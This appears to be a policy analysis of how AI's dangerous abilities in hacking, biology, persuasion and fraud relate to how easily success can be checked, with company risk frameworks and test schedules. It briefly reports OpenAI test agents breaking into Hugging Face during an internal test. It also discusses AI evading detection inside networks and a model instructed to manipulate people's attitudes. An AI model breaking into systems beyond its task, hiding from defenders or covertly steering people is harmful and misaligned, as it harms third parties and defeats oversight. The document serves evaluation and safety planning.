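| Taking over a test network | Excellent: a secret string | Automates, with no active defender | Very fast: from no successes to only successes on Zero Energy | Little known: one break-in, by a developer's own test agents |
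| Exploiting a known software flaw | Excellent: the access works or it doesn't | Automates on benchmarks | Fast: months ahead of trend | Some: more attacks on public flaws, cause uncertain |
| Finding a new flaw that matters | Weak until someone builds an exploit | AI searches, people confirm | Uncertain: no benchmark is hard enough | Little: attackers seldom use flaws that AI found |
| Staying hidden in a network | Poor: silence proves nothing | Automates about half the time in tests | Almost none between two models | Unknown: nobody counts unnoticed attacks |
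| Answering biology questions | Excellent: an answer key | Automates | Slow in late 2026 | None shown: safe tests only |
| Predicting biological measurements | Good where measurements exist | Automates, below the levels that would cause concern | Mostly flat between two models | None shown: safe tests only |
| Carrying out laboratory work | Objective but slow | Mostly assists | Unclear: one trial, older models | None shown: safe trials only |
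| Changing political opinions | Poor: slow, noisy surveys | Automates conversations | Steady: newer models beat campaign advertisements | Little: effects fade |
| Starting a scam | Fair: clicks and replies | Automates in tests, assists criminals | Unknown: no common scale | Some: victims' reports mention AI |
| Collecting the money | Clear, but slow and hard to repeat | People do most of it | Unknown: no tests | Some, in the same reports |

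### First, fastest, highest

The prediction that AI automates easily checked tasks first fits these cases poorly. AI could change political opinions at least as early as it could complete hacking tasks of similar length, and earlier models seem to have been good at finding software flaws before they could build powerful exploits. Ease of checking predicts harm even less well. Fraud has the clearest record of losses that victims link to AI, although checking whether a scam works is slow and costly for the fraudster.

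The table fits the speed prediction better. The two tasks on which AI has improved fastest have excellent checks, and AI has barely improved at staying hidden, which has a poor one. But biology questions and biological predictions also have good checks, and AI has made little recent progress on either. A good check may therefore be necessary for fast progress but not sufficient.

Even this weaker claim is hard to establish, because AI's progress on a task is hard to measure without a good check. The table gives no clear speed for four tasks, none of which has a check that is both quick and reliable. AI could have improved rapidly at one of them without anyone being able to show it.

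As for the highest level AI reaches, it far outscores individual experts on virology questions, which have an answer key. It also beat champion debaters at changing opinions, a task with a poor check, though mainly by writing faster. Hacking tasks have the best checks, but the main tests measure AI by how long the tasks would take an expert. They don't show whether AI has passed the best human attackers, which is the comparison this prediction requires.

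### How little four fields can prove

Hacking, biology, fraud and persuasion can be ranked in 24 orders. If the quality of their checks is unrelated to how fast AI has improved, rankings by the two measures still have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly. If a ranking with one neighbouring pair swapped also counts as a match, three more orders qualify and the chance rises to 4 in 24, or one in six.

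The person ranking the fields also has some choice. Biology could go near the top because it has answer keys or near the bottom because it requires laboratory work. If it can go in any of the four places while the other fields keep their order, there are four possible rankings, and the chance that one of them matches perfectly is again one in six. Someone who already knows how AI has done can easily settle on the ranking that fits, without meaning to cheat. The table has the same weakness, because whoever chose its tasks and categories had already seen the results.

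Rating the checks before looking at the results would remove that freedom, but four fields would still be too few. Six fields would be much better, because they can be ordered in 720 ways. Splitting the four fields into ten tasks helps less than it seems to, because tasks in the same field share many of the same causes.

### Comparisons inside one field

Those shared causes become an advantage when we compare two tasks from the same field. Neither physical work nor a shortage of public code can explain why AI improved more at one kind of hacking than at another. Five comparisons of this kind bear on the claim:

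- AI has clearly improved at exploiting software flaws, but its gain in finding them is uncertain.
- Between two OpenAI models, finding and exploiting weaknesses improved far more than evasion did.
- GPT-5 beat a published record in a robotic laboratory that measured every mixture, whereas agents that had to choose the next experiment did badly.
- Choosing replies by their predicted effect made open models more persuasive, while copying successful conversations added almost nothing.
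- In romance scams, people still handle the payment, which has the clearest result, while AI helps with the conversation before it.

The first four pairs support the claim and the last contradicts it, at least if a clear outcome is what makes a check good. If checks were irrelevant and each pair were equally likely to support or contradict the claim, at least four of the five would support it about 19% of the time (6 in 32). The evidence is therefore modest, and the pairs also differ in ways other than their checks.

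### How companies have rated the risks

AI companies rate their own models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a rating rises. OpenAI's upper levels are High and Critical. Anthropic uses numbered safety levels, and in 2025 Level 3 was the first above its baseline. The companies' own documents, beginning with Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), give this order:

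| Date | Model | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Level 3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High for biology and chemistry |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | The same rating for a general-purpose model |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | First High for hacking |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | First Critical for hacking, with biology still High |
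| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | First released model rated High for AI self-improvement |

At face value, this order refutes the claim. Hacking has better checks than biology, yet at OpenAI biology reached High almost seven months earlier.

One reply is that the early biology ratings were precautions. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger protections when it released the model. Its misuse policy also focused on weapons that could cause mass casualties, so it was mainly looking for that kind of danger. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced the first High rating for biology, although OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

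Precaution can't explain the order by itself, because the first High rating for hacking was also a precaution. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it can't be certain the model has the abilities in question. But OpenAI required more evidence for hacking. A model had to pass all three of its hacking tests, and even that was not sufficient. The previous coding model had missed the rating because it was not consistent enough. The score on OpenAI's consistency benchmark then rose only from 87% to 90%, so the date of the rating depended heavily on where OpenAI had set the threshold.

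OpenAI's standard for biology is looser than its standard for hacking, which required a pass on every test. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model passed three of the four biology tests for a High rating. On one of those three, it answered 63% of the questions correctly, against a threshold of 80%, but it passed with 90% because OpenAI counts a refusal as a success in case it hides real knowledge. If OpenAI had required a pass on every biology test, GPT-6 Astra would have missed the High rating more than a year after ChatGPT agent received it.

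The two High ratings also describe different abilities. In biology, High means a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. In hacking, it means a model removes obstacles to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks. Verifier's law is about automation, so an early High rating in biology for helping novices doesn't contradict it.

OpenAI's two Critical ratings are more alike. A model can reach Critical in biology by completing the whole engineering process without human intervention, or by helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat. In hacking, it has to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems, with little or no human direction. AI reached this level in hacking first, as verifier's law predicts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how one model found unknown flaws in a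 hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The same model fell short of every threshold on OpenAI's four tests for Critical biological ability.

The ratings are therefore consistent with the claim but support it only weakly, because hacking would also have reached Critical first if AI simply advanced faster on digital work. AI self-improvement is close to programming, but no released OpenAI model reached High for it until November 2026, according to the passage of the GPT-6.2 system card that Mowshowitz quotes.

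The thresholds are also partly guesswork. OpenAI says they are difficult to set for its new biology tests, and Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, describes a similar difficulty for hacking. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a level for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI doesn't rate, but one company's level isn't enough to compare persuasion with the other fields.

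### Digital work, examples and demand

AI has improved at very different speeds on different digital tasks, so the fact that hacking takes place entirely on computers may not fully explain why AI has advanced fastest at it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for hacking, and GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, reached Critical. Between the same two models, scores on two tests of predicting how altered proteins behave went from 0.529 to 0.528 and from 0.30 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect and OpenAI would start to worry at 0.60.

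This comparison also fits poorly with the idea that easily checked tasks are automated first, because a computer can score the predictions instantly. But one of the tests uses measurements of only 411 protein variants, which gives a model much less to practice on than hacking does. Noise in the measurements may also keep even an excellent model's score well below 1.

Staying hidden in a network is as digital as building exploits, but success is much harder to check, so it could show whether AI automates some tasks first because they are digital or because they are easy to verify. If AI becomes as good at evasion as it is at building exploits while success remains hard to check, that favours the digital explanation. If evasion lags until someone finds a reliable way to tell whether an intruder has been noticed, that favours verifiability.

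AI became persuasive early, and the many human examples it could learn from explain this better than automatic success checks do. Such examples may also help explain its early progress in hacking, since models can learn from a vast amount of public code and security research. Biologists, by contrast, leave much of their practical knowledge unwritten.

Test results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, hint that examples can matter even where the check is excellent. The US standards agency NIST found that it reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, while the American models that are best at hacking averaged 28.5. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 also did not gain full control through any of 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, while the best models averaged 20.

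The Decoder links this gap to an American official's accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, a practice called distillation. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 might have learned little about hacking because the Anthropic model refused to demonstrate it. Nobody has proved the accusation, and a weaker hacking score could have many other causes.

The effects of examples and checks are hard to separate because any attempt that passes a check can become a new example for the model. A cleaner test would use a task with a perfect check and no human examples, such as programming in a newly invented language with unfamiliar rules. The check would seem to matter more than human examples if models learned this language through practice about as fast as they learned established ones, and less if they stayed far behind despite heavy practice.

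Commercial demand is another possible cause. Customers pay for coding tools, so developers have reason to improve them regardless of how good the automatic checks are. The first model rated High for hacking was a coding product. OpenAI had trained an earlier model in the same line, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on real software engineering tasks and already considered it very capable at hacking.

Demand alone is not enough for AI to automate a task. Drug companies would presumably pay well for an AI that chose good experiments, but models still choose them poorly. Demand may also depend partly on checks, because customers can test code before relying on it.

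To separate the effect of demand from that of verifiability, we would need to see spending change while the checks stay the same. If developers invested as heavily in choosing experiments as they have in coding, and AI improved at it as quickly as it did at coding without any better way to score its choices, demand would be the better predictor. Rapid progress on a checkable task that nobody pays for, such as an obscure kind of logic puzzle, would suggest that verifiability matters more.

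### What Moonshot removed

Hacking ability may also carry over from other training, especially in programming. GPT-5.3-Codex can't be used to measure how much carries over, because OpenAI had also trained it to identify software vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Moonshot has published a more useful comparison of two versions of a model, one of which had less training related to hacking. This is close to the comparison that could test Millidge's theory about Mythos Preview.

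According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed while training the successor to Kimi K3 that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced the improvement to security-related material in the training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed both from the training of the released version and kept the general coding tasks.

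Moonshot then tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software. A model had three attempts at each flaw and succeeded if it could run code of its choice. The version with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the old Kimi K3 solved 33.3% and a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%.

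Even with the material removed, the score rose by 47.7 points from one generation to the next, 83% of the 57.2 points it would have risen otherwise. But the removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts may also hide some of the loss, because a less reliable model can still succeed on its last try.

The test was probably small, perhaps only 21 tasks, because the four scores match 19, 17, 7 and 18 successes out of 21. In that case, the model completed only two fewer tasks after the material was removed, a difference that chance could easily produce. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is too large to attribute to chance so easily. The result is therefore better evidence that hacking ability remained after the removal than that the removal helped.

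This counts against the idea that a model needs special practice at hacking to become good at it. It also casts doubt on Moonshot's account of where the ability came from, unless the filter missed much of the relevant material. The released model could also have kept security knowledge from earlier training, since the filter applied to the new training and the model builds on the same foundation as Kimi K3.

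Better general coding may explain most of the gain in exploits, although the score on Moonshot's own test of long programming projects rose only from 56 for the previous model to 61 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That test and the exploit test use different scales, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But an exploit takes several steps, so a small improvement in coding could still produce a large gain in exploits.

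The experiment can't show whether checks matter, because the general coding that Moonshot kept is also full of automatic checks. Moonshot removed text and practice tasks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Both versions came from the same company and were given the same digital tasks, so comparing them can't show whether digital work or commercial demand drives progress.

A developer could separate these causes by training more versions of the same model. One version could keep the security text and leave only the security tasks out of reinforcement learning, which would show how much practicing hacking adds to reading about it. Another could keep all the ordinary code as reading material but leave out the coding practice that tests score automatically. If hacking ability then collapsed, the skill that carries over from ordinary coding would depend on automatic checks, though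 on checks of harmless tasks. If most of the ability survived, it would have come mainly from the example code.

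## Which dangerous capabilities to test first

AI developers and government institutes can't test every new model for every dangerous ability, so they have to choose which to test first. One policy is to start with tasks that have good success checks and repeat those tests often, because AI may improve at them within months. An opposing policy is to spend more on tasks with poor checks, because nobody would notice AI getting better at them without slow and expensive trials.

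### The case for each policy

Verifier's law is a reason to test easily checked tasks first, and its prediction about speed has held up better than its prediction about order. The time horizon for hacking was doubling in under five months, so hacking ability can change a lot in a year without tests. Automatic checks can also produce results soon enough to act on. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that its unreleased Astra model might have Critical hacking ability, then extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

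Even with a cheap automatic check, a test can take a lot of work to build. A typical run on Zero Energy cost a few hundred dollars, but AISI had spent five months preparing the network, which two models beat every time.

The case for the opposing policy is that fast progress on checkable tasks is easy to notice. If a new model is much better at hacking, its developer, outside testers and customers will probably all see it, so one more test adds little. But an improvement in advising a novice in a laboratory may not show until somebody runs a trial. Trials as slow as Active Site's have to start before there is any evidence of danger. They may also miss the danger, since Active Site's trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

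Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret missing evidence. People who trust verifier's law take the lack of measured progress on hard-to-check tasks as a sign that progress is slow, while sceptics attribute it to a lack of tests. Existing results can't settle this, because the tasks whose rate of improvement is unclear are also the ones that lack a quick, reliable check.

### What a test is worth

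Neither policy can be right for every risk. A test's priority depends on how likely the danger is, how severe it would be, how much the extra warning would help and what the test costs. A rough way to combine these is

value of a test = likelihood × severity × share of harm that warning prevents × chance that the test detects the danger / cost.

All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Fast risk, good check | Slow risk, poor check |
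|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI reaches the dangerous level within a year | 60% | 10% |
| Harm if it does and nobody has prepared | 100 | 2,000 |
| Share of that harm that earlier warning would prevent | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that the test detects the danger | 100% | 75% |
| Expected harm prevented | 12 | 60 |
| Cost of the test | 1 | 4 |
| Harm prevented per unit of cost | 12 | 15 |

The slow risk comes first for testing, although it is a sixth as likely as the fast risk and its test costs four times as much. A warning helps less with the fast risk because people would soon notice it without a test.

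Running the cheap test four times costs the same as running the expensive test once. Even perfect warning of the fast risk could prevent only 60 units of expected harm (60% of 100), the same amount that one run of the expensive test prevents. The later runs of the cheap test would therefore have to be extremely useful to justify skipping the expensive one.

But this ranking is easily reversed. If the slow test had Active Site's 36% chance of detecting the danger, its value would fall from 15 to 7.2 and the fast risk would come first. Halving the likelihood of the slow risk would have almost the same effect. Nobody knows the real likelihoods to within a factor of two, so this kind of calculation can't produce a precise order. It is more useful for finding which number matters. Here, a larger trial that is more likely to detect the danger might help more than further argument about likelihood.

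### The measurement trap

Tasks that are quick and easy to check are also easy to train on and test. Test suites therefore fill up with them, which makes the link between checks and progress look stronger in published results than it is. METR's comparison of different fields and tests for dangerous abilities both have this problem.

Suppose there are 100 dangerous tasks with good automatic checks and 100 with poor ones, and AI improves sharply at 30 of each in a year, so checks make no difference. If testers cover 80 of the checkable tasks but only 10 of the others, they will report about 24 sharp improvements on checkable tasks and three on the rest. Anyone who counts those reports will wrongly conclude that sharp improvements are eight times as common on checkable tasks.

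Comparing rates removes this error, because 24 out of 80 and 3 out of 10 are both 30%. But with only 10 tests, the true rate for hard-to-check tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Rates are also misleading if testers build their few slow tests only where they already expect progress.

The trap can affect which risks a company tracks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling severe risks, tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, including that OpenAI can measure the relevant ability. A slow trial would satisfy this criterion, so abilities without an automatic check can still qualify. But an ability that nobody yet knows how to measure can at most go on a secondary list for further research.

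Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a clearer example. One of its thresholds covers AI that could automate research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields. Anthropic also argues that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats, which is a good reason to start there however easy it is to assess. Still, if models became able to automate weapons research first, these tests would be unlikely to detect it.

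### The risks that companies track

OpenAI now has two frameworks. It wrote the newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Google DeepMind works under Google's framework, which Google revised in April 2026.

| Framework | Hacking | Biological and chemical weapons | Manipulation | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Tracked | Tracked | Dropped in April 2025 | Tracked |
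| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Three tiers | Three tiers | Listed, without tiers | Part of "loss of control" |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | One critical level | One critical level and a lower one | One exploratory level | Two critical levels |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No threshold of its own | Two thresholds | None | One threshold |

All three companies also consider the danger that a model might act against its developer's wishes. None of them lists fraud as a separate severe risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even the FTC's highest estimate of American fraud losses in 2024, $195.9 billion, is just short of the financial threshold, and AI caused only part of those losses.

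Severity seems to explain these lists better than verifiability does. Biological weapons appear in all four frameworks, even though the decisive tests are slow. Hacking has the best checks, but Anthropic's policy gives it no threshold of its own. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, so a company can evidently test for an ability and act on the result without a formal threshold.

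Verifiability has more influence on how companies test for risks than on which risks they choose. OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", on every model its framework covers. It then checks their results with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts. Abilities that are hard to check automatically are therefore on the list but are tested much less often.

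Two of the three companies have changed their frameworks this year, and the third plans to. Google's April revision added lower warning levels for some risks, though not for manipulation. Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy in 2026, and the July version was still listed as current on its website on 2 December. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. After the break-in at Hugging Face and the first signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI announced that it needed "a broader approach" and would revise the framework.

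AISI covers a wider range. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes hacking, chemistry, biology and autonomous action, along with less obvious subjects such as people's use of AI for emotional support. AISI has also run some of the largest experiments on persuasion. In a way it follows both policies, repeating quick hacking tests on new models while funding slow studies of abilities that are hard to check. Its publications don't show how it divides its budget between the two.

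### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion was one of the four risks in the first version of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying it did not meet the new framework's definition of severe harm, which all covered risks must meet. The company also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, such as rules for labelling AI-generated content. It did not mention any difficulty with measuring persuasion. OpenAI continued to ban the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate misuse.

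OpenAI's secondary list still includes part of the risk. One entry covers models that carry out long attacks without human direction, including tricking people when the attack requires it. This kind of deception is closer to fraud than to political persuasion.

Fortune (2025) reported that the wider revision split safety experts. Some praised its clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted some of the other changes but wrote that he was "definitely not okay with" dropping persuasion. He also objected to defending only against threats that the company can describe in detail. He was discussing models that act autonomously, but his argument applies at least as well to persuasion, where the harm could build up through many small effects that nobody can trace.

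Later evidence gives OpenAI's decision some support. Effects on political opinion fade, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely changed people's views. But OpenAI didn't have these results when it made the decision, and they don't cover every kind of influence. A company that looked only at opinions could also underestimate the danger, because the versions of an AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most petition signatures.

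The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, counts harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, alongside hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI therefore includes manipulation again in its newer framework, but calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but is still working out how to assess manipulation. It argues that monitoring a model after release often works better against manipulation than testing it beforehand.

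Monitoring can catch things a test would miss, such as a network of fake accounts. But it shows who is trying to manipulate people and not whether they succeed, and a developer can monitor only the models it runs itself. If anyone will be able to download a model, a test before release may be the developer's last chance to find out what the model can do.

Google includes manipulation among its main risks. Its threshold is a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for such a model, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Google still describes both the threshold and its assessment of the risk as exploratory. Google DeepMind (2026) has tested manipulation by randomly assigning people to a model that was told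 to steer them, a model that wasn't, or no AI. The researchers measured people's attitudes before and after, and recorded what they did. The second policy would pay for slow trials like this one.

### A few months of warning

How much warning defenders get depends on how soon a dangerous ability becomes available without safeguards. Developers of closed models can monitor users, block accounts and withdraw a model. None of this works once people have downloaded an open model, and they can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. Defenders can therefore use the time that open models take to match closed ones to prepare.

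For hacking, AISI estimates this gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from short exercises, where GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February. The 7-month figure comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse there than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not the best even at its release. The gap may therefore be wider for long attacks, though AISI has fewer test networks than short exercises and treats this evidence as weaker.

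Open models are also cheaper. A long run on a test network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, which helps when a reliable check can pick out the successes.

If horizons double every 4.7 months and open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, the best open models can handle tasks about 36% to 55% as long as the best closed models can. AISI warns that this gap may change after jumps like Mythos Preview's. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that American government tests found Chinese models still behind, in line with AISI's estimate.

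AISI measured this gap only for hacking, so its measurement can't show how long defenders would have in biology or persuasion. If the gap in biology were similar, results from a slow trial might come too late to give any warning. Active Site tested models from mid-2025 and published its results in February 2026, by which time a four-month gap would already have closed.

Forecasts could provide earlier warning, but those for hacking have been too low. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for 2025 was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but models scored 20 percentage points higher than forecast on Cybench, a hacking test.

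AISI also underestimated at first how fast AI's hacking abilities would grow. It cut its estimate of their doubling time by almost half within three months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. These errors are a reason to prepare for hacking abilities earlier than forecasts suggest.

It is unclear whether the same holds for abilities that are hard to check, because scoring a forecast requires a clear result. The measurement trap affects forecasting too, and we don't know whether people underestimate or overestimate progress in persuasion.

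### How often to repeat a test

If an ability doubles every D months and testers measure it every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) between tests:

| Doubling time | Tests every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months (hacking, February 2026 estimate) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 8 months (hacking, November 2025 estimate) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 20 months (self-driving) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

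GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic has committed to publish a report on its models' risks every 3 to 6 months. Under the EU's code, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. At the February doubling time, models could handle hacking tasks 2.4 times as long at the end of a six-month gap as at the start.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the safety margin. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous. In the worst case, a model passes the alert level just after a test and nobody finds out until the next one. Developers then still need time to prepare safeguards. The longest safe gap between tests is therefore

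T = D × log₂(dangerous level / alert level) − preparation time.

For example, suppose a horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous, the alert is set at 10 hours, and safeguards take three months to prepare. The horizon must double twice to go from the alert to the dangerous level. If it doubles every 8 months, that takes 16 months, so testers could wait 16 − 3 = 13 months between tests. They could wait only 6.4 months if it doubles every 4.7 months.

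Now suppose they plan for 8 months and the true figure is 4.7. The model reaches the dangerous level after 9.4 months, which is 3.6 months before the next test. Safeguards take three months after the test, so the danger goes unaddressed for 6.6 months. The error that causes this delay is no bigger than the one AISI found in its own estimate.

When a test is too slow to repeat often, testers can lower the alert level instead. To make a 13-month gap safe at the faster rate, they would have to set the alert at about 3.8 hours instead of 10. The lower level would cause more false alarms and lead to more safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Google allows for either testing more often or changing the alert level if progress becomes too fast for its safety margin.

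The formula is based on steady growth, but hacking ability has also advanced in jumps. On Zero Energy, one generation of models never succeeded and the next always did, so a fixed schedule could easily have missed the change. Testing every major new model is safer. Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions if their abilities have grown enough to affect the risk. Even testing before release can be too late, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test. Testing for hacking ability therefore has to begin during training, and automatic checks make that practical.

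Nobody can run an eight-week laboratory trial on every version of every model. OpenAI's combination of quick tests and occasional in-depth studies is a reasonable compromise if the quick tests predict what the slow ones would find. That is doubtful in biology, where models were already outscoring experts on virology questions when Active Site's trial found no clear benefit for novices. A good quick score can't replace the trial, but a change in the quick results can show when to repeat it. One such change is that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants.
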